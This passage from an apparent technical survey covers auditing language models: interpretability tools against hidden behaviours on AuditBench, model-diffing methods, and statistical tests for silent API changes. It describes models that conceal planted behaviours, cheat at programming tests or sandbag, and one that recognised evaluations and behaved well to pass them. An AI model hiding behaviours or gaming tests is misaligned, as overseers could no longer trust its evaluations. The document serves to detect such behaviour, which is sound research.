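| Chat, plus the model writing the user's next message in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied replies whose opening words are fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

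The three best tools all used a helper model to write varied prompts and run them in bulk, without inspecting the internals of the model under study. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

How much inside access helped depended on how the researchers had trained the altered model. The five inside tools, including SAEs and activation oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. When the training against confessing was stronger, the tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points.

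SAEs did help to find one model's dislike of AI regulation. The investigator found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight with an SAE, after noticing features for regulation and criticism of government and asking about AI policy. Activation oracles raised the number of successful runs to 14, and two of the outside tools raised it to 15. But no inside tool helped with a model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. When that model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator usually inferred the behaviour from that.

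Evidence was often not enough to identify a model's behaviour. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and did not work out the behaviour. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

Skilled questioning therefore beat access to the model's insides on AuditBench, with some qualifications. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is well behind today's best models, and a stronger one might make better use of noisy evidence. The best questioning tools also rely on fixing the model's opening words or having it continue raw text, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. Finally, most of these hidden behaviours appeared in the answers once someone found the right question, but Sheshadri and colleagues cite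 another auditing game, about models that deliberately underperform, in which outputs alone were not enough.

### Full understanding, useful tools or assurance

Cammarata is the most optimistic of the researchers discussed here about understanding whole networks. Cammarata considers most neurons readable already, reports readable neurons even in models with trillions of weights, and proposes having AI agents run huge numbers of experiments on neurons and their connections. This approach would avoid dictionaries that change with each random start, but it would still leave a huge number of neuron labels.

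Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up trying to reverse-engineer networks for now. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team would instead work on particular safety problems and measure whether its methods help. One of their examples is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which measured misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

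This is a stronger argument for access to a model's internals than anything in AuditBench, because here the model's answers alone were misleading. The 8% is only a rough measure, because the intervention removed just part of the awareness, and the false confessions in AuditBench suggest that steering can itself create misbehaviour.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. Over the previous year, it had turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. It now concentrates on catching misaligned reasoning that models do not write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

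Lindsey argues that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, AuditBench may underestimate the future value of interpretability tools, because it tested them on an older model that does not reason at length before answering.

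Other researchers doubt that any of this can support a guarantee. Some had hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let them verify a claim such as "this model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose point out that this assumes a single correct list, and their results suggest that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of features. Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, and say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

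The measured results support the pragmatic view best. The SAE that exposed the dislike of regulation was useful because the investigator treated its features as a lead and then questioned the model. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because tools that inspect a model's internals failed on many models that did have hidden behaviours.

### Watching one model over time

A provider could run some of these tools continuously. It might choose a few hundred features or probes for properties such as flattery, refusal or awareness of being tested, and record how often each activates on a fixed set of prompts and on a sample of real conversations. It could also track the assistant axis to detect drift within conversations. Probes and SAEs use little enough compute to run continuously, but the provider would probably have to limit NLAs to passages that another tool had flagged.

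Such a monitor might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release, but only if someone had set it to watch for flattery, which OpenAI's release tests did not measure. It would have been less useful for detecting the fault that affected Anthropic's models on TPU chips, in which the software dropped the most probable token after the model had computed its activations. The activations would have looked normal until a wrongly chosen word became part of the input.

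Absorption could also mislead the provider. Suppose the provider monitors a general feature for refusing refunds, and the chatbot starts refusing refunds on lamps. If the dictionary has a more specific feature for refusing lamp refunds, the general one may stay inactive while refusals rise.

A change may also involve something for which the dictionary has no feature. It would then show up, at most, as a larger reconstruction error. The provider could set an alarm for such increases, but many unusual requests arriving together could also trigger the alarm, and it would not show what the model had started to do.

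## Does comparing two versions make inspection easier?

Programmers usually check an update with a diff, a tool that shows only the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks. Researchers look for what differs between two versions instead of studying how either one works. *Model diffing*, a reference entry on the term, traces it to a post about the views of the researcher Chris Olah and credits Anthropic's interpretability team with popularising it.

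The difference between two versions of a model is likely to be simpler than the model itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the original training, so its effects should be limited in scope. Several studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or redirects abilities the model already had, though Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which most features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary still matched the model after fine-tuning.

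Unlike a list of a program's changed lines, a list of a model's changed weights would be as unreadable as the weights themselves. Each method of model diffing therefore has to turn the difference into features, words or sample answers.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder describes their activations with a single list of feature strengths, f. Each feature has one arrow for the old model and another for the new one:

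ĥ_old = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ,old + b_old
ĥ_new = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ,new + b_new

If a feature matters only to the new model, its old arrow should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two arrows:

Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (‖dⱼ,new‖ − ‖dⱼ,old‖) / max(‖dⱼ,new‖, ‖dⱼ,old‖))

A score of 1 means only the new model has the feature, 0 means only the old one has it, and 0.5 means the arrows are equally long.

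Minder and colleagues used this method to compare the small model Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chat assistant. The original type of crosscoder marked 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but most of them were also in the earlier version. The errors came from the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. This penalty grows with the length of both arrows.

Suppose a feature has strength 1, and its true arrow has length 1 in the new model and 0.3 in the old, which gives a score of 0.85. If the crosscoder assigns a length of d to the old model's arrow, the reconstruction error and penalty for that arrow add up to (0.3 − d)² + αd. With α at 0.6, this sum is smallest when d is zero. The same penalty shortens the new model's arrow only to 0.7, so the score becomes 1 and the feature looks entirely new.

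The penalty can also split one feature into two. A shared feature with two arrows of length 1 adds 2α to the penalty when its strength is 1. Two separate features, one for each model, add α each, so the total is the same and the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with arrows pointing in exactly the same direction.

To expose these false discoveries, they measured how well each supposedly new feature explained the old model's activations. They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a variant of the TopK limit on active features. BatchTopK adds no penalty for keeping a short arrow, and splitting a feature takes up two of the limited places for active features instead of one. The change largely removed both errors. The remaining chat features included one for users stating something false and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

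The repaired crosscoder still described only part of the change. In one test, the researchers took the old model's activations, added what the crosscoder learned about the chat version, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This closed 78% of the gap between the two versions' next-token probabilities near the start of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour over whole replies as the part it reconstructed.

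Very narrow changes are harder for a crosscoder to find because they barely affect the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) address this in *Delta-Crosscoder* by reserving 80% of the dictionary for differences and adding another term to the loss:

loss_Δ = ‖(h_new − h_old) − (D_new − D_old) · z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ holds the strengths of the reserved features, and D_new and D_old hold their arrows. The crosscoder now has to predict the difference between the two models' activations without using the shared features. The training text also includes replies written by each version, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

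Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models with planted changes, such as false facts about baking or a tendency to give dangerous advice. They counted a success only if adding or subtracting a feature's arrow changed the behaviour as expected. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while earlier types of crosscoder succeeded on four to six. Adding the baking feature to the original model made its answers support the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each reserved feature's arrows for the two copies were almost equally long, so the method did not produce a false difference.

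*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) favours the more direct approach of training a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences alone. Whichever type of dictionary they use, researchers still have to check its features. An old feature may look new because its direction changed during fine-tuning, and Barez and colleagues advise treating every feature that seems to belong to only one model as a hypothesis.

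### Two models with different designs

A provider may replace a model with one of a different design while keeping the name. If the two models' lists of activations differ in length, one can't be subtracted from the other, but a crosscoder can still give each model its own arrows. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, using a dictionary with one section for each model and a third for shared features. In tests on artificial data, their crosscoder found more of the real differences than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false ones too.

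Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It reports a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Suppressing the Qwen feature made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The Qwen feature reappeared in all five repeats of the experiment, and the Llama feature in four.

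These two features came from a list of thousands, of which Anthropic expects only a small fraction to matter. Anthropic suggests that the method might have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. That is speculation, since nobody outside OpenAI had both versions of the model, and the published experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Traces in unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method that needs no dictionary, which they call the Activation Difference Lens. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the passages.

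The researchers interpreted the average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a model's activations during a short prompt and recorded which words the model then predicted. Second, they added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered an unrelated question. In the second test, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with an answer that began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

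The researchers tested 33 altered models, built from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights. GPT-5 tried to identify what each altered model had learned, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how often GPT-5 scored at least 2, which generally required identifying the broad subject or behaviour.

| What GPT-5 could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% |
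| Activation differences, up to 5 questions to both models | 91% |
| Up to 50 questions to both models, no activation differences | 39% |

This is a much larger advantage for inside access than Sheshadri and colleagues measured on AuditBench. But the details were harder to recover, and even with the differences and five questions, GPT-5 scored 4 or better for only 30% of the models.

The researchers warn that these changes may have been artificially easy to find. All the training examples for one of these models shared a subject, such as cake, so the model could improve its predictions by always leaning towards that subject, even when processing text about something else. When the researchers removed the revealing direction from the activations, all three models they tested predicted their own training data less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. Overfitting to the narrow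 examples would explain these results.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one part to ten. At equal parts, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace. A real product update probably resembles this broad training more than it resembles training on 40,000 documents about a single false fact, so the 91% does not measure the chance of identifying a real update. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt about tests of interpretability tools in general, because most such tests rely on behaviours planted by narrow training.

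### Words that become slightly more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a way to detect some of these diluted changes without using activations. For each token v and piece of text x, they subtract the old model's score from the new one's:

Δᵥ(x) = zᵥ,new(x) − zᵥ,old(x)

Suppose the most likely next word has a score of 10, and fine-tuning raises the score of "cake" from −5 to −2. "Cake" becomes about 20 times as likely, but its probability is still below one in 100,000. The change is obvious from the scores, even though nobody would notice it from the answers.

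For each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, which produces 30,000 lists. Tokens that appear in many of the lists are probably connected with the training, because the texts have little in common. The method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part planted material.

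Kocher and colleagues then tried a harder case, an open copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. The copy, built on Llama 3.3 70B, had learned to hide 52 false beliefs about what automated graders prefer. A single pass turned up words related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one of the beliefs was that graders like chocolate in recipes, even where it does not belong.

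The results depended on which text the researchers used. Words for colours appeared with Spanish or multilingual text, because one planted belief was about colours in Spanish answers. Someone who tested only in English could have missed that belief.

A list of words is also much less informative than a description of behaviour. Kocher and colleagues could match "Kotlin", a programming language, to a planted belief about one of its features because they had the full list of beliefs. An investigator without that list of beliefs would know only to ask the model about Kotlin. The method can also group words that tend to rise together. For a model trained on both cakes and computer code, this separated the two subjects, but another group was almost entirely capitalised word fragments from the headings of the training documents.

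An altered model might also be able to describe its own changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on using many models whose changes they already knew. The add-on can then be attached to another compatible fine-tuned model to make that model describe in English how fine-tuning changed it. The researchers demonstrated this on hidden behaviours and newly learned facts, and call the results a proof of concept.

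### Reading the answers side by side

All these methods need either weights or complete lists of scores, which an ordinary customer cannot get. Even endpoints that return log probabilities leave out most of the unlikely words that Diff Mining relies on. But a customer can save the old version's answers and compare them with new ones.

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users to two models and had a third model list the differences within each pair of answers. Software then grouped similar differences, and a model summarised each group in a sentence, such as "the new version uses more tables". Another model checked these claims on 500 different prompts, recording how often each behaviour appeared and how often it came from the version named in the claim.

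The results were about as accurate and interesting as those of a method based on a sparse autoencoder, and usually described behaviour in more general terms. The autoencoder read the finished answers through a separate model, so neither method used the internals of the models being compared. The results therefore do not show that access to those internals is worthless.

Kempf and colleagues also compared two real versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a later preview. With both methods, they found differences that Google had not documented. They confirmed by direct count that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

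Neither method could find a change that the answers did not show. One version of Gemma had learned to assume its user was a woman, but its answers to the chosen prompts never showed this. The methods instead detected shorter and sometimes broken answers, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

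Better prompts might also help. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a language model that writes its own prompts for both versions and follows up on their responses. It found that Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named its story heroes Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used varied names. It seldom reported a difference when it was given the same model twice.

In another test, the researchers made a model switch to its less common style of Python indentation whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. An investigator that could see both versions noticed the new indentation but missed the connection with animals. One that saw only the altered model reported an unrelated quirk about characters' names. Both indentation styles are normal, so nothing looked suspicious without the old version. For subtle changes like this one, comparing versions nearly always worked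 better than auditing a single model.

The investigator also failed to find Gemma's assumption about women, though it found several other real differences. Google DeepMind blames the test model for the failure, because the training that planted the assumption had changed so much else. A real update can have side effects too, which could just as easily distract an investigator from the change that matters.

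### Keeping something to compare

Model diffing can explain a silent change only if someone saved the necessary material from before the change. Some methods require much more of it than others.

| Method | What someone must keep from the old version |
|---|---|
| Crosscoder | The weights, or activations on a very large amount of text |
| Activation Difference Lens | The texts and five average lists of activations |
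| Diff Mining | Scores for the whole vocabulary at about 30,000 positions |
| Reading paired answers | The prompts and answers |
| Investigator that asks its own questions | A working copy |

The second row is short because subtracting two averages gives the same result as averaging the differences. A provider could keep those five lists for every version at almost no cost, but they would show little about a broad update. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model. Customers of a closed model can usually save only its answers, and they have to do so before they know a change is coming. After the change, they can't ask the old version any new questions.

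Providers are in a stronger position because they have the weights and can run both versions on the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic has already used model diffing on a large commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how its awareness of being tested developed during training. But most measured results come from models with 1 to 32 billion weights and from changes that researchers planted. The comparisons of Gemini versions involved real updates, but without a complete list of what had changed, nobody can say how many differences the methods missed.

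### Many small updates

A provider that updates a model often, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could compare each version with the one before, but it would have to check a new list of candidate features every time. A single crosscoder can also include all the versions. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one that gives each feature a separate arrow for every model and measures each model's share of the total arrow length. Across a series of updates, these shares could show roughly when a feature appeared.

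A feature's direction may also change between updates. Suppose it turns by 10 degrees each time, always the same way. A detector built for the first version would still read the feature at 98% of its strength after one update but at zero after nine, even though no single update would look alarming. To keep features matched, Barez and colleagues describe starting the training of each version's autoencoder from the previous version's autoencoder. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* likewise favours a separate dictionary for each stage, because one shared dictionary can average away a feature's rotation. With either approach, monitors still need to compare the latest version with a much older one as well as with the one just before it.

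### When the weights are the same

Comparing weights would have shown no difference for any of the three Claude Code problems in spring 2026, because all three were outside the model. It also would not explain a change in an assistant's behaviour caused by its memory filling up. In these cases, a provider that tests the two dated models on identical text will correctly find that they are the same, even though users are getting different answers.

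Comparing the whole system's answers would work better in these cases, provided the test conditions include whatever has changed. Short test conversations would never trigger a fault that affects only sessions left idle for an hour. An assistant tested with an empty memory will not show the effects of six months of notes, so its operator would have to keep dated copies of the memory as well as the model.

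## How can outputs alone show that a model has changed?

A customer who has saved a model's old answers can use a two-sample test to judge whether its new answers differ by more than chance. Since 2024, researchers have made such tests much cheaper and used them to find dozens of suspected changes that companies did not explain.

### Comparing whole answers

The most familiar check is to repeat a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from several months apart on the same tasks, and found that performance had improved on some and fallen on others. Doing this continuously is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day for $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. A benchmark score also leaves out most of the information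 in an answer. If a model starts writing twice as much but gets the same questions right, its score stays the same.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues compare the text itself. Their test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It then computes a score:

score = (average agreement within the old batch) + (average agreement within the new batch) − 2 × (average agreement between the batches)

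The score, called the maximum mean discrepancy, tends to be near zero if both batches come from the same distribution. It is high if answers are more similar to others in their own batch than to those in the other batch.

Suppose a model answers "the red car" and "the red bus" before a suspected change, and "a blue car" and "a blue bus" after it. The two old answers agree in two word positions, and so do the two new ones. An old and a new answer agree in half a position on average, so the score is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. A permutation test checks whether 3 is unusually high by shuffling the answers into new batches and recomputing the score, though four answers can form two pairs in only three ways.

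| First batch | Second batch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the red car, the red bus | a blue car, a blue bus | 3 |
| the red car, a blue car | the red bus, a blue bus | 0 |
| the red car, a blue bus | the red bus, a blue car | −3 |

The real division has the highest score, but this is very weak evidence because with only three possible divisions, it would happen by chance about a third of the time. With ten answers in each batch, there are 92,378 possible divisions. If the real one scores higher than 95% of a random sample of them, the test reports a change, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

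Gao and colleagues tried this by having models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages for 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of ten continuations per passage, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized models and for models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It was much less likely to detect a difference when the two versions differed only in storing weights with 16 or 32 bits. It almost always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except within the Llama family, where it missed about a quarter of the swaps.

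Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as a different model would. At the time, only two of the companies disclosed any optimisation that alters answers. Each audit cost less than $1. The researchers compared the endpoints with a reference copy instead of with the endpoints' own earlier answers, so the results do not show when these endpoints began to differ, or whether they had ever matched Meta's weights.

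### Word counts and ranks

Simple properties of the text can also reveal a change. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measured features such as length, sentiment and variety of vocabulary in thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets written by five OpenAI models. It compared each feature using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the old texts but 55% of the new ones have fewer than 100 words, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points.

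Word count was the most sensitive single feature, but it needed a lot of text. Dima and colleagues mixed the output of an older model with that of its successor in varying proportions. With 11,000 texts in each batch, the test detected a three-percentage-point rise in the successor's share 97% of the time, but never detected a two-point rise. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point rise 84% of the time, but never detected a one-point rise.

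The researchers also added a line to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B, telling it to ignore the statement that it was the darkest and saddest model ever. Its individual book reviews looked normal, but across 3,000 of them average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, a drop the test easily detected. A line about being the brightest and happiest model also lowered average sentiment, to 0.48. A customer who saw such a drop would know that something had changed but might guess the wrong cause.

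The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer requests because the researchers run a trusted copy of the model on their own computer. They ask the endpoint each question once and the copy 100 times. They use the copy to score how unlikely each answer's tokens are, then rank the endpoint's answer among the copy's 100. If the endpoint runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks for many questions should be evenly spread. They check this with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test for uneven spread, and raise an alarm if the ranks are too uneven.

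In the experiments, a simulated provider secretly sent some requests to an altered model. Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every share of requests sent to that model, from none to all.

| Altered model | Average detection rate with 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits per weight | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits per weight | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits per weight | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits per weight | 13% |
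| Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits per weight | 5% |
| Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 9B with a hidden prompt against its safeguards | 86–90% |

The 5% in the fifth row is no better than the false alarm rate, so the test could not detect that change. It did avoid a mistake that affected Gao and colleagues' earlier method. One company's Mistral endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. The earlier method reported a difference every time, but only 21% of the time after Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

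The rank test works only for models whose weights are public. Tests against a reference copy must also allow for legitimate differences, because companies run the same model with different default temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted the tests of Gao and Zhu and their colleagues so that such differences would not trigger them. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. The company's own method first corrects for a shift in the whole batch and then counts individual answers that are still very unlikely. It detected the same substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

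A customer who compares an endpoint's current outputs with its past outputs has fewer other explanations to rule out, because a new default temperature or system prompt is also a change worth knowing about.

### The log probabilities of one token

Log probabilities make that comparison very cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send an endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. They repeat the request several times, and do the same again later. The values fluctuate slightly, for the same reasons that an unchanged model gave 80 answers about Richard Feynman, so the researchers average them for each token. Their statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages:

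S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ,old − āᵢ,new|

Here n is the number of different tokens across all the lists, and āᵢ is the average log probability of token i. Suppose three tokens appeared, with old averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 and new averages of −0.53, −1.15 and −3.10. The differences are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, so S, their average, is 0.06. If a list leaves out one of the tokens, the researchers give that token the lowest value in the list, since its true value cannot be higher. A permutation test shuffles the old and new replies together to estimate how often chance alone would produce an S of at least 0.06.

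Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It creates 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest changes include a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation and the removal of one weight in 1,024. They applied the benchmark to five models with up to 8 billion weights and compared three methods, using ten samples per prompt from each version.

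| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour. Each test needs ten rounds from before a change and ten from after it, so the result would not be immediate.

Log probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, since the 95% intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). The methods differ much more clearly in cost and in sensitivity to the smallest changes. Log probability tracking could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions could do so only when about one in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. Model Equality Testing's low score partly reflects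 the choice of changes, because the people who designed log probability tracking also designed TinyChange and deliberately filled it with small changes.

All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with low-rank adapters, the small trained additions used in the experiments on emergent misalignment. One step of adapter training changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as much as one step of full fine-tuning.

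### Why an unrelated prompt works

The letter "x" has nothing to do with the conversations in the fine-tuning data, yet it was enough to reveal the training. This is possible because a model uses mostly the same weights for every input. Training on one subject adjusts those weights, which slightly changes the calculation for other subjects too.

Suppose a model scores a token by multiplying two activations by the weights (0.5, 0.3) and adding the results. The prompt "x" produces activations of (1, 2), so the token's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1. A programming question produces activations of (3, 1). Training the model to score this token higher after programming questions moves the weights in the direction of those activations, for example by 0.01 × (3, 1), to (0.53, 0.31). This also changes the score after "x", to 0.53 × 1 + 0.31 × 2 = 1.15. That score would have stayed the same only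 if the two lists of activations had been exactly perpendicular, which is very unlikely in a real model.

The rise of 0.05 is easy to measure from log probabilities but very hard to see in the answers. If the token's probability was 50% before the change, it is now 51.2%. A customer counting how often the token appears would need about 25,000 replies from before the change and another 25,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false alarm rate.

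Whole answers can still reveal larger changes of this kind. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on their Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the examples, their test detected the training more than half the time.

In Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues' experiments, a longer prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01. But a one-letter prompt can miss some changes. If a router sends only long questions to a different model, "x" still goes to the old one. A change that makes the model end its answers sooner may also not affect the first token.

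### Monitoring 189 endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues then used the method on real services. For more than four months in 2025, they sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by ten companies. They collected over 1.7 million replies and found 37 suspected changes.

| Company | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
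| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers had no list of real changes to check against, so they set a strict threshold. They compared each 24-hour period with the one before it and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The 37 cases are therefore unlikely to be chance fluctuations, but the count leaves out most of the subtle changes the method can detect in the laboratory.

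Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that alone does not explain the difference. The endpoints of OpenAI and xAI had one suspected change in 9.7 years of combined monitoring, while those of the other companies had 36 in 33.1 years. A company that runs an open-weight model can quantize it, change the software or substitute another version, even though the weights that anyone can download stay the same.

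In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the companies about changes they had detected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The statistic does not identify the cause of a change. Some of the changes may have been harmless. At one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably means the company had made a superficial change to the software that converts between text and tokens.

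### Prompts with two tied answers

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. For these endpoints, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for border inputs, which are prompts that leave two tokens tied for the highest score. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change in the model can break the tie and make one of the tokens appear almost every time.

If two tokens are tied and a change raises the score of one by 0.05, as in the example above, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.01, the softmax formula first divides the scores by 0.01, so the gap becomes 5 and the probability rises from 50% to 99.3%. A few replies at this temperature are enough to reveal a change that would take tens of thousands of replies to detect at temperature 1.

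The researchers express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how often even the best possible test misses a small change:

SNR² = (1 / T²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h

Here T is the temperature, h is the direction in which the weights move, and J describes how quickly each token's score responds to the weights. Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of the token draw, which measures how much the drawn token varies by chance. With only two possible tokens, the formula becomes

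SNR² = u² · p(1 − p) / T²

where p is the probability of one token and u is how quickly the gap between the two scores changes. The table gives the ratio for u = 1, once for tied tokens and once for tokens whose scores are 1 apart.

| Temperature | Scores tied | Scores 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

At temperature 1, it hardly matters which prompt the tester chooses. At lower temperatures, the choice decides everything. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call this a phase transition and prove it for any number of tokens:

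- If one token alone has the highest score, SNR² → 0 as T → 0.
- If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, SNR² → ∞ as T → 0.

The second result fails only for changes that move all the tied scores by exactly the same amount, which almost no change does.

Exact ties between tokens should almost never occur, because scores can take so many values, but the researchers found many prompts that behave as if there were a tie. They attribute this to rounding and to run-to-run variation, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens even at temperature zero. This test therefore depends partly on variation that complicates other tests.

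However, the theory may not fully describe what happens at temperature zero. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that many endpoints behave differently at zero than at temperatures just above it. Some services probably handle zero as a special case, but Chauvin has no full explanation.

To find border inputs, the tester sends thousands of one-token prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies don't all begin with the same token. The tester then collects 50 replies to each selected prompt as a reference. Later checks use five border inputs and collect three one-token replies to each, 15 in total.

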